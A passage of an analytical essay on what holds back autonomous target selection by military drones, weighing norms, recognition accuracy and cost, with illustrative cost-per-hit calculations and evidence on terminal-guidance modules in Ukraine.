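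Anthropic's refusal was serious, since the company risked contracts and its standing with the government. But it did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was too unreliable for them and the necessary guardrails did not exist. He had offered to work with the department on reliability. His objection was therefore partly that the machines aren't good enough. Norms still mattered, because a company that cared only about revenue would have sold an unreliable product to a customer who insisted on it. Anthropic decided how reliable the product had to be based on what it thought it owed to soldiers and civilians.

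It is much less clear that Anthropic's refusal held back any weapon. Amodei promised a smooth handover if the department chose another provider. The recognition software on cheap drones is also far smaller than a model like Claude, so a drone maker could do without Anthropic.

Suppliers can stop a buyer by refusing to sell only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of *n* suppliers refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is *rⁿ*. If *r* is 80 percent, five suppliers would all refuse about 33 percent of the time, and ten about 11 percent. Real suppliers' decisions aren't independent. A norm that engineers share across the industry would make joint refusal more likely, and a government that punishes the first company to refuse makes it less likely.

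The White House memorandum sought to weaken this channel three months after the dispute. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or block an AI system that American forces depend on. It also tells them to buy from several vendors and, with temporary exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects the clause on blocking to the Anthropic dispute. A company can still decline to sell, but it would have much less power to stop the military from using its system after delivery.

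### Does a country under attack owe restraint?

Ukraine's stated rule is stricter than the American one. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stage of an interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ministry's rules cover only how crews operate particular systems. It is unclear what would happen to a unit that broke those rules. The article also relays a drone engineer's account of a strike in which no human had any link to the drones.

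Some people in the Ukrainian debate regard the ethics of autonomy as a luxury for countries at peace. Their argument is about survival. Russia invaded, it hunts Ukrainian drone pilots, and it has fielded the V2U. If jamming defeats a piloted drone where an autonomous one could have been used, Ukrainian soldiers may die for a rule their enemy does not follow. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with that to some extent.

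Hoskins predicts what countries will do, which doesn't settle what they are obliged to do. The laws of war bind both sides equally, whoever started the fighting, so Ukraine must still distinguish civilians from combatants even though it was invaded. Those laws protect wounded and surrendering Russians, and also civilians in occupied towns, most of whom are Ukrainian citizens.

But distinction does not by itself require a human to choose every target. The ministry's rule goes further than the law, and survival is a serious reason to reconsider it. If a drone could tell a tank from a tractor as well as a tired pilot can, a commander who sent it into an area without civilians would have a good case that the rule leads to deaths and protects nobody. If it couldn't, the rule would help ensure the distinction that the law requires. Much of the disagreement about whether Ukraine can keep the norm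 therefore depends on how well drones recognise objects.

Hoskins also doubts that keeping a human in the decision achieves much, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If he is right, Ukraine could keep its rule while the human decision it protects becomes a formality.

### How practice makes norms

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, researchers in international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, have a theory of how that happens. They argue that norms come from practices, meaning patterned ways of doing things, as well as from treaties and public debate. The ways armies routinely develop, test and operate weapons can come to count as appropriate without any government deciding that they should.

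The theory separates "fundamental" norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, from "procedural" norms, which concern what works well inside an organisation. An air-defence crew, for example, learns that trusting the computer is good procedure, because missiles arrive faster than people can think. Once enough crews work that way, and other countries copy them to keep up, the procedure starts to define how much human control is acceptable anywhere. Bode and Huelss call this "silent norm-making". Their main evidence comes from air-defence systems that shot down airliners or friendly aircraft by mistake. People were formally in control, but the way they worked with the machine had made their control nearly meaningless.

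Directive 3000.09 offers some support for the idea that practice changes norms, because it exempts from senior review defensive weapons that navies had already used for decades. But officials may have exempted them because the missiles these weapons target are easy to recognise and contain no people. In that case, the norm had never forbidden this use, so practice didn't change it.

The theory helps the norms view by explaining how norms can affect armies without a treaty. An officer who would never launch a drone to search for and attack targets on its own, because his unit doesn't do that, is following a norm even if he has never read a directive. But the theory also poses a problem for the view, because a norm that rests on routine can gradually weaken as the routine changes.

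Suppose that in the earlier inequality, *G* > *C* + *N*, the gain *G* is 6, the extra cost *C* is 2 and the weight of the norm *N* is 5, so a force holds back. Its crews then get used to terminal guidance, then to software that suggests targets, and then to approving nearly every suggestion. If each habit takes 1 off *N*, *N* falls to 2 and the force adopts autonomous target selection, although *G* and *C* have not changed. An observer who saw only the end might conclude that the norm had never mattered. In practice, prices would probably fall over the same years, which would make it very hard to separate the effect of lower costs from that of a weaker norm.

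Efficiency can become the standard of good conduct. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officers who build careers there may come to see a low cost per hit as professional conduct and a pilot's hesitation as a fault. Bode and Huelss would expect this to change what those officers consider right.

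### Is restraint cheap talk?

Sceptics reply that declarations of restraint prove little while the weapon doesn't work. When the United States adopted its directive in 2012, no cheap drone could reliably find a tank by itself. It gave up almost nothing by promising human judgment, and the promise pleased allies. The sceptics expect governments to keep such promises until autonomy starts to win battles, and then to reinterpret or drop them. The June 2026 memorandum, which ordered a rewrite just as the technology was becoming useful, looks like an example.

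Defenders of the norms view can reasonably reply that a promise made easily can become hard to break, because it creates offices, forms, training courses and lawyers with the authority to say no. The White House memorandum complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", and there would be no need to remove rules that restrained nobody. But the complaint is about military AI in general, and any administration has a motive to blame its predecessors. A procedure that delays a weapon for two years is also a weaker barrier than a refusal.

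Restraint in the use of working systems such as the Altius is better evidence that norms are the barrier, though some of that restraint reflects remaining flaws in the machines. Arms companies' hypocrisy is also evidence. Bode and Huelss quote an observation that these companies "play up" the autonomy of their products in marketing and play it down before the United Nations. They would have no reason to play it down if nobody objected to autonomy.

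Together, these points make it hard to believe that *N* is zero, but they don't show that it is large. The US government quickly turned against its own rules, which suggests that *N* shrinks when restraint becomes a disadvantage.

### What the norms view predicts

If norms are the barrier, an army that answers to courts, allies and voters should keep humans choosing targets for longer than one that doesn't, even where both face the same jamming and can buy the same module at the same low price. The two should adopt autonomy at about the same time if cost is the barrier.

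If norms are the barrier, militaries should also adopt autonomous targeting soon after it is permitted. If the Pentagon relaxes Directive 3000.09 and American units soon begin to use self-targeting modes that their drones already had, the old rule was holding them back. That would not be the case if they began only after the software improved. This test works only if prices and accuracy stay roughly constant in the meantime, and both are changing fast.

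If norms are the barrier, armies that use autonomous targeting should try to hide it or falsely claim that people supervise their drones. The reaction to early cases should also affect later ones. Other armies should hold back after a strike on civilians that ends careers or leads allies to deny a country access to their bases. After a series of successful attacks that draws no protest, the next army should be more willing to use autonomous targeting, even if its drones have become no cheaper or more accurate.

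## The case that telling targets apart is the barrier

A commander with the money for autonomous drones and no moral objection to them may still refuse to launch one that can't tell the enemy's trucks from his own. On this view, armies held back because the machines made too many mistakes. Chatham House (2018) concluded that a drone hunting one person could not confirm from its camera that it had found that person and would kill nobody else. It judged that letting a drone decide whether a target met the criteria for an attack was "still several years away".

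A drone may be wasted on a decoy or kill civilians. It may also attack a friendly truck and kill the people it was meant to help, which even an army that cares nothing for civilians wants to avoid.

### Camouflage, distance and clutter

Recognition software learns from labelled pictures and works best on things that resemble them. Soldiers have every reason to make their vehicles look different.

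Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how much camouflage impairs a detector. At TNO, a Dutch research institute, they trained one on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. The score combines finding a vehicle with naming its type. Branches and other foliage lowered it more than covers designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

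These were close-up pictures taken from the ground, and the vehicles were usually easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Vehicles are harder to see from a drone, but identifying the exact model may only sometimes be necessary. The test included the Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the T-90, which Russia uses, so a mistake about the type can be a mistake about the side. Both armies also use T-72s, so even perfect recognition of that type wouldn't show which side a tank belonged to.

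Better training recovered some of the loss. When Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the detector got no worse at recognising uncovered ones. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised the score to 62.6. The difficulty with camouflage therefore comes partly from a shortage of training pictures that show it. An army can fix that cheaply, but the fix lasts only until the enemy changes its camouflage.

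Distance makes it hard even to detect people and vehicles. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested how well widely used detectors could find both in new military footage with snow, rain and trees. None scored above 10 percent on objects that covered less than about 32 by 32 pixels in aerial footage. The scoring was strict, since it penalised a detector for leaving out a tank's gun barrel, and nobody had trained these detectors on military images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. But the task was also much easier than distinction. Tanks and family cars both counted as "vehicle", so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a detector could tell them apart.

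At night, a drone can use a thermal camera, which shows heat. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested software that detects drones in thermal images. It did worst against buildings and other urban backgrounds, and its performance fell sharply for targets smaller than the finest grid cells it divides an image into. More training images may not help much with such small targets. A sharper camera might, but it costs more.

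A model's average accuracy can also hide poor results in some conditions. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose model on identifying vehicle types in 289 images from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video and 88 percent on another, but only 45 percent on the third. The model had no special training for the task, so a purpose-built system should do better. Still, an officer who had tested it only on the two easier videos would have trusted it far too much. Alblas and colleagues explain that such surprises are hard to prevent because testers can try only a limited sample of an endless variety of images, and a buyer may not know which images a supplier's model was trained on.

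Smoke, dust, wrecked vehicles and unusual viewing angles make targets harder to tell apart on the battlefield, according to Ukrainian experts in RBC-Ukraine's *Які ключові ризики несе ШІ на фронті* (2026). They also expect the enemy to work out which features the software relies on and change them by using dummies or altering silhouettes.

Some distinctions are harder than others even in a clear picture. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three small commercial AI models in a simulated air defence, where they had to pick out hostile drones from unlabelled images. They attacked at most one bird in 240 games but attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more. Birds are shaped differently from drones, whereas the civilian drones differed from the hostile ones mainly in colour, markings and build. Applying the laws of war often depends on even subtler signs, such as whether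 a soldier is trying to surrender.

### Why the surroundings matter as much as the software

The number of wrongful attacks also depends on what else is in the search area. Suppose a drone's software recognises 90 percent of military vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road with one military vehicle and 99 civilian ones, it will pick out an average of 0.9 military vehicles and 0.99 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets will be civilian. In a field with ten military vehicles and one tractor, it will pick out an average of nine military vehicles and 0.01 tractors. A careful commander could use the same software in the field but not on the road.

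This means a single accuracy figure is nearly useless for deciding whether a drone is safe to launch, and that a force can reduce mistakes by choosing where to send the drone, even without better software.

Human pilots make mistakes too. CSIS argues that recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided that armies keep updating it with recent data from the front. According to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database, even celebrated precision weapons under human control have often struck the wrong places. A drone that chooses its own targets would therefore be an improvement if it did better than a tired pilot with a flickering picture, in the same place and against the same deceptions.

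### What Carnegie found to be slowing military AI

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of what slows the American military's adoption of AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds eight barriers: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, difficulty fitting new equipment into units, and human oversight. He puts technical problems first because the other barriers don't matter until a drone works.

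Recognition is a large part of those technical problems. The best detectors that can run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Extra sensors and computing power would help, but they add weight, drain the battery and cost money. Steckler therefore expects capable autonomy soon on large aircraft, such as Anduril's uncrewed companion for fighter jets, while small expendable drones still need significant breakthroughs. Even if software can tell targets apart, the hardware needed to run it may be too heavy and expensive for a $400 drone.

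He also doubts that good results in tests will carry over to combat. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Waymo's driverless cars have far better sensors than a small drone and drive only on roads the company has checked, but they still get help from remote staff in difficult situations.

Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which Steckler takes as a sign that people still outperform autonomous systems. This is weak evidence, because a drone with terminal guidance also needs a pilot. Steckler also describes an American warship captain who, while fighting the Houthis in 2024, delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. This example is more relevant, but Steckler attributes the delay to missing doctrine and training, and the captain may not have been worried about any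 particular error.

The paper supports the recognition view most strongly when it considers a war for survival. Steckler expects such a war to remove most political and bureaucratic resistance, but he thinks commanders would still refuse equipment "that puts their own forces at unacceptable risk". Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of fully autonomous weapons, especially if false alarms could lead to friendly fire. Soldiers worry much less about equipment that simply doesn't work. One told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

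The paper gives less support to the idea that target recognition is the only barrier, or even the main one in the United States. The Pentagon's Replicator programme planned to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 but had delivered only hundreds by then. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucratic hurdles, which would have caused the same delay even if the drones could recognise targets perfectly.

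### Who has to pay for distinction

If telling targets apart is what makes autonomy difficult and expensive, a user who doesn't care about doing so pays less. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, agrees that separating enemies from friends on a battlefield still requires people. But he argues that the better sensors and most of the onboard computing serve to tell targets apart, so someone willing to attack anybody could do without them. He puts the price of a guidance module at about $500 and thinks autonomous search and target selection for attacks on civilians would probably be similarly inexpensive. He quotes Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that if you don't care about civilians, "you can simply hit any target that moves".

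Only an army that wants to spare civilians has to wait until accurate recognition is cheap and light enough for an expendable drone, so high prices do the least to stop the people most willing to harm civilians. Choussat thinks that if indiscriminate drones don't already exist, ethics and better military uses for the money are holding them back more than engineering is.

Some readers of Choussat's essay pointed out that people who want to kill at random already have cheaper ways to do it. Almost everyone else who fights wants to hit combatants and spare the people around them, so for them the barrier is still identifying targets. Other readers doubted that a small group could do the necessary engineering and testing in secret. Choussat accepted that the ability to tell targets apart is useful in most wars, and thinks this is why capable states haven't mass-produced indiscriminate drones.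 But he replied that drones without this ability will always be cheaper to build, which tempts builders to leave it out.

The war in Ukraine shows that a drone pilot's ability to look before striking isn't enough to make war more humane. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV pilots, who can see what they are about to hit, strike clearly civilian targets so often that people call it a "human safari". Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in two parts of Kherson that appeared to target civilians deliberately, which better recognition software would not have prevented. These strikes are evidence against one reader's argument that drones should make war more humane because a pilot who is in no danger has time to look and can't blame a wrongful attack on fear or confusion.

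A force that behaves like this has little reason to delay autonomy for the sake of civilians. In July 2026 a Russian drone that had chosen its own target killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). But these cases also raise a problem for the recognition view. If concern for civilians had been the main reason to keep humans in charge, Russian units that lacked it should have given up their pilots years ago. They mostly kept them, so they must have had another reason, which could have been the risk to their own troops, the number of drones wasted on decoys, or the price.

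### Putting a price on mistakes

The cost-per-hit formula can include mistakes. As before, *c* is the price of the drone, *m* the price of the added equipment and *p′* the probability of a hit. Let *q* be the probability that a launch ends in a wrongful attack, and *L* the loss that the user counts for each one. The cost per hit is then

(*c* + *m* + *qL*)/*p′*

*L* describes how the user behaves, not what a life is worth. It is high for an army that imprisons officers over civilian deaths or loses allies because of them, and close to zero for one that ignores such deaths. Friendly fire also counts, so even a brutal army has a high *L* when its drones search near its own trenches.

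In this example, all figures are illustrative. An autonomous drone costs $400 plus $300 for the equipment that chooses targets. It hits on 40 percent of launches and makes a wrongful attack on 2 percent, or one for every 20 hits, so each hit costs $1,750 plus a twentieth of *L*. A piloted drone that costs $400 and hits 20 percent of the time costs $2,000 per hit, if its pilot makes no wrongful attacks. The autonomous drone is then cheaper per hit only if *L* is below $5,000. If jamming cuts the pilot's hit rate to 10 percent, a piloted hit costs $4,000, and the autonomous drone is cheaper for any *L* below $45,000.

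The table gives the largest *L* at which autonomous target selection still beats the piloted drone.

| Wrongful attacks per launch | Pilot hits 20% | Pilot hits 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 2% | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| 0.2% | $50,000 | $450,000 |

Making the software ten times less likely to attack wrongly raises the limit tenfold. Heavy jamming raises it ninefold without any improvement in the software. An army can therefore switch to autonomous target selection because jamming makes its pilots miss more often, even if its machines have become no better at telling targets apart. The switch may not mean that recognition has become good enough.

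Decoys lower the hit rate in the formula. The autonomous drone has to hit more than 35 percent of the time for each hit to cost less than the piloted drone's $2,000, even if *L* is zero. If decoys draw one in eight of the hits it would otherwise have scored, and the pilot isn't fooled, the autonomous drone loses its cost advantage. So even an army that doesn't care about civilians has a reason to want good recognition.

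The calculation changes again if the pilot makes mistakes. If 1 percent of piloted launches end in a wrongful attack and 20 percent hit their target, there is one wrongful attack for every 20 hits, the same as for the autonomous drone. *L* then adds the same amount to both sides, and the autonomous drone is cheaper however much its user cares about mistakes. A careful army therefore can't decide whether to use the autonomous drone from tests that measure only the machine's errors.

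*L* also differs from *N*, the weight of the norm in the earlier inequality. *L* matters only when the machine makes a mistake, so it has less effect as recognition improves. Someone who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill objects to correct attacks too, so better software wouldn't satisfy them. Human control should therefore fade as *q* falls if recognition is the real barrier, but not if the barrier is an objection to machines choosing at all.

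### The cheaper rival

Terminal guidance is another alternative to the autonomous drone, and it leaves a person to recognise the target. The Kyiv Independent compares the software's part to focus tracking in a digital camera. The $440 drone from the earlier example, which has a $40 module and hits 40 percent of the time, costs $1,100 per hit. The autonomous drone costs $1,750 per hit before counting its mistakes, so it is more expensive even when *L* is zero.

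On these numbers, autonomous target selection makes sense only where pilots have trouble locking on to a target. Terminal guidance costs as much as autonomous selection when its hit rate falls to about 25 percent, which could happen under heavy jamming or beyond the reach of an affordable radio link. If the hit rate falls to 10 percent, terminal guidance costs $4,400 per hit, and autonomous selection is cheaper for any *L* below $53,000.

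A shortage of pilots would make autonomy attractive sooner. In the earlier example, the crew cost $600 a launch for terminal guidance and $60 for an autonomous drone. At those rates, a hit costs $2,600 with terminal guidance and $1,900 plus the same twentieth of *L* with autonomous selection. Autonomous selection is then cheaper for any *L* below $14,000, even where the pilot could have locked on easily. But an army can save this labour only if it lets the drones attack without a person checking each target.

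Where pilots can't lock on to targets also affects who is at risk from a drone's mistakes. Far behind the enemy's front line, a drone is unlikely to hit the attacker's own soldiers, so commanders lose their selfish reason to worry about mistakes. But it is more likely to encounter buses, delivery vans and people going to work. Restraint there depends mostly on how much the attacker cares about civilians.

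## How jamming and falling prices spread terminal guidance in Ukraine

If the cost view is right, terminal guidance should have spread in Ukraine as jamming made piloted drones miss more often and guidance modules got cheaper. Both changes happened between 2023 and 2026, while the country's drone industry grew. Savchii and Schönborn estimate in *Ukraine’s Defense Tech Industry* that Ukraine built about 2,000 drones in 2022, 600,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

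Terminal guidance spread in those years, but seemingly more slowly than one of its main developers predicted. Many units instead dealt with jamming by running a cable to the drone, which left the pilot in charge.

### How often FPV drones missed

The highest claimed failure rate comes from a Russian counter-drone unit, which told the newspaper Izvestia that 90 percent of the FPV drones Ukraine sent against positions around Bakhmut never reached their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. This is weak evidence because the unit was describing its own success.

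Ukrainian and outside estimates of hit rates are less extreme but still low. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, and that new pilots' rate could be as low as 10 percent. The official named jamming as the main problem, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. That November, pilots told the Wall Street Journal that about one FPV drone in five hit its target, according to *Kyiv’s Drone Suppliers Ramp Up Production of Cheap EW-Proof Computer-Guided Drones*, UAS Vision's repost of the newspaper's report. *Engines of war* cites a failure rate of 60 to 80 percent from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Savchii and Schönborn use a Swedish Defence Research Agency estimate that 20 to 50 percent of missions hit their target, depending on the operator's experience.

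So a hit rate of 20 to 50 percent is a reasonable summary, though beginners do worse. CSIS's baseline of 10 to 20 percent for drones without guidance is at or below the bottom of this range, which makes the improvement it attributes to modules look larger.

Jamming was only one reason for the misses. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes Jajcay's six months on an attack drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. His missions succeeded 20 to 30 percent of the time, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*. Parts often failed, jammers cut the signal, and a big tree could block it. Rain or darkness could keep the drones on the ground.

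A guidance module can prevent only some misses. It takes over if a jammer or a hill cuts the radio link near the target, but it can't help a drone whose parts fail on the way. If 20 percent of drones hit and half of the misses come from losing the link near the target, a perfect module would raise the hit rate to 60 percent. If link loss near the target caused only a quarter of the misses, the hit rate would rise to 40 percent.

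Still, the timing fits the claim that jamming created the demand. According to the Christian Science Monitor, jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Hit rates fell as jammers multiplied, and suppliers began selling guidance modules in quantity at about the same time.

### How a drone locks on, and where it fails

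Expensive missiles have had terminal guidance since the 1970s. The cheap version in Ukraine's drones uses a technique called pixel-lock. Once the pilot has marked a target, the software stores that patch of the image and searches each new frame for the patch that most resembles it. The target looks bigger and shows different sides as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the stored patch.

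Software of this kind can follow an object without identifying it. It would track a tractor just as it would a tank, so the pilot alone judges whether the target is lawful. Newer modules add some recognition. The TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, has a mode that uses a neural network tuned for armoured vehicles, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

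Modules differ in how far from the target they can take over. The TFL-1 guides the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. The drones in the Wall Street Journal's report could lock on from about a kilometre away, well beyond the reach of the short-range jammers around a target. The LITAVR, a Ukrainian drone that shoots down other drones, can lock on from up to two kilometres away in good weather.

A longer range gives more protection from jamming but leaves more time for the scene to change after the pilot has decided. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 450 metres in about 16 seconds and two kilometres in 72. If the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack during that time.

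The most important weakness comes before the drone locks onto its target. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop, where engineers explained that Russia was mostly trying to fill pilots' video with static so that they couldn't mark a target, rather than trying to take control of the drones. Oleksiy Babenko, founder of the drone maker Vyriy, reported the same problem in 2024.

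Wind is another difficulty. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, that terminal guidance sometimes works adequately, but that a gust near the ground can carry the drone off course. A human pilot might circle back for another try, but the software can't initiate one. The difficulties CSIS lists also include fast-moving or camouflaged targets and sensors that malfunction in harsh weather.

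Even a successful attack may be less precise than the word "lock" suggests. Ukrainian forces expected guided drones to strike within what CSIS calls a "reasonable radius", not to hit a particular point on the target. That may be good enough against a truck, but a hit on a tank could do little damage if it misses the weak spot an experienced pilot would aim for.

### How many drones carried a module

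The share for 2023 is unknown but was probably close to zero. As late as November 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian suppliers were moving from prototypes to industrial output.

The figures for 2024 are better. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about half of one percent of the nearly two million built. NORDA Dynamics, whose Underdog module steers a drone to a target the pilot has picked, told Reuters it had sold more than 15,000 units of its software to drone makers and delivered over 10,000 of them. Some of those units may have gone into the drones that CSIS counts, but even if none did, the two figures together come to only about 1 percent of Savchii and Schönborn's 2.2 million. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said at the time that the military was using such systems selectively, in special operations.

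Supply grew in 2025. Auterion, an American company, planned to deliver tens of thousands of its Skynode guidance computers from early that year, and Vyriy began mass production of a drone with the TFL-1 built in. But if Auterion's figure meant 50,000, its Skynodes would have equipped little more than 1 percent of the four million drones Ukraine built. In June the Institute for the Study of War published an assessment titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). That autumn, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that development of autonomous technology had boomed since the summer, but that the equipment was reaching units unevenly, so many soldiers had never used it. Bison's comrades had "not seen widespread practical use" of it.

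By August 2026 Ukraine's forces were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, and more than 200 companies were making AI-enabled drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI. Its statement, which LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reported on 18 August, did not give the share of drones that already had them.

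Ukraine also says that the number of AI-assisted strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times report. This figure doesn't show what share of all strikes AI assisted. If the total number of strikes stayed the same, a tenfold rise could mean an increase from 1 percent to about 10 percent, or from 5 percent to about half. "AI-assisted" may also include strikes in which software helped find the target but a pilot flew the drone all the way.

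| Year | Drones built | Known guidance modules or AI drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 600,000 | Unknown | Unknown, probably near zero |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 10,000 drones on order; 15,000 software units sold by NORDA | About 0.5 to 1 percent |
| 2025 | 4 million | Tens of thousands planned by one supplier | Unknown, probably above 1 percent |
| 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; AI-assisted strikes up tenfold | Unknown |

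In autumn 2025 Yaroslav Azhniuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, expected most front-line drones to have autonomy like the TFL-1's within six to nine months, or by about the middle of 2026. That probably didn't happen, because the ministry announced a goal in August and would likely have announced the milestone instead if it had been reached.

### What the modules cost and what they achieved

"None of this is new," Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, told the Wall Street Journal. "The difference is the price." In 2024 Vyriy was using an off-the-shelf computer and a camera that each cost about $15. Auterion's Skynode, which also handles communications and networking, cost about as much as an Android smartphone.

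Meier's explanation is only partly right. Samuel Bendett, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters in 2024 that the Ukrainian systems were often based on commercial technology that had been available before the war. If suitable hardware was already cheap in 2022, falling chip prices can't explain why modules arrived two years later. By then, jamming had created a need for them, companies had had time to write the software, and Ukraine was building enough drones to spread the cost of that work. The price of a finished module fell partly because of these changes.

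The TFL-1 module probably costs between $40 and $100, though its exact price is hard to establish. UAS Vision puts it at under $100 and says this is well below 10 percent of the cost of a typical FPV drone. But a $100 module would add 20 percent to the cost of an average FPV drone, which Savchii and Schönborn put at $500. It would add only 10 percent to the cost of a drone with a thermal camera, which is about $1,000. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that building the TFL-1 into the Vyriy-10 raised the drone's cost by 10 percent, to around $450, which implies that the module added about $40.

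The makers promise two to four times as many successful strikes with the module. If they are right, spending 10 percent more cuts the cost per hit by 45 to 73 percent, and any army that cares about cost per hit should want the module on all its drones.

In early tests the TFL-1 hit its target in all ten launches. Ten launches are too few to show that the module is perfect, because one that hits three times in four would hit ten in a row about once in every 18 series. The 412th Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules and reported more modest results in combat, with success in about half of its first 20 uses. This is the most useful figure available, since the brigade was a customer and the targets were real. But the sample is small, and a true success rate anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 percent could easily have produced the same result.

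A $500 drone with a $100 guidance module costs $1,200 per hit if it hits half the time. Without the module, the same drone costs $2,500 per hit if it hits 20 percent of the time and $1,000 if it hits 50 percent of the time. The module therefore saves money if the brigade's ordinary drones hit less than about 42 percent of the time. Most units probably fell below that rate, and new pilots certainly did, but a unit of excellent pilots might have gained nothing.

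Makers' figures can also differ from soldiers' because they measure different things. Babenko said that about nine in ten of Vyriy's drones succeeded once the pilot had engaged the autopilot, which leaves out every drone that failed before then. The overall hit rate is the share of launched drones that get close enough to lock on, multiplied by the share of those that then hit. If 90 percent hit after locking on, an overall rate of 50 percent means that only about 56 percent of launched drones locked on. To reach the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS estimates, between 78 and 89 percent would have to lock on. That looks optimistic, given how many of Jajcay's problems arose before the final approach.

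NORDA's evidence for Underdog is mostly anecdotal. In 2024 its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, could confirm the destruction of three tanks and many strikes on logistics targets. He said jammers around valuable targets often made it impossible to confirm a strike by video, so results are hardest to check where the module should help most. Vovchuk also said the system had made it possible to attack jammer-protected targets that "previously it was not cost-effective to hit". NORDA has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim fits the cost view, which predicts that modules will go first where jamming has made piloted attacks too expensive.

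F-Drones has built terminal guidance into every LITAVR interceptor since March 2026 without changing the price of 83,000 hryvnias, or roughly $2,000, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR*. The company accepted a smaller profit to do this, presumably because dozens of others are working on the same technology for interceptors. Jamming may also matter less here than speed, because the LITAVR flies at up to 300 kilometres an hour, which leaves a human pilot very little time to correct a mistake.

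| Product | Price | Reported result | Source of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyriy autopilot (2024) | About $30 for computer and camera | 9 in 10 once engaged | Maker |
| TFL-1 | About $40 to $100 | 10 of 10 in trials; about half of 20 combat uses | Early tests; Nemesis brigade |
| Vyriy-10 with TFL-1 (2025) | About $450 for the whole drone | Two to four times as effective | Makers |
| Underdog | Unknown | Three tanks confirmed by late 2024 | Maker |
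| LITAVR (2026) | UAH 83,000 for the whole drone, unchanged | Hit rate unknown | None |

Modules spread slowly despite these prices. After at least a year of sales, only about 1 percent of drones had one, even though a module that costs less than $100 and doubles the hit rate would pay for itself on the first few drones. Some of the delay came from production and procurement, since companies had to make modules fit hundreds of drone types and the military had to certify them. Soldiers' doubts probably slowed adoption further. The real improvement was also likely smaller than advertised, and many units had likely found another way to deal with jamming.

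### Other ways to beat a jammer

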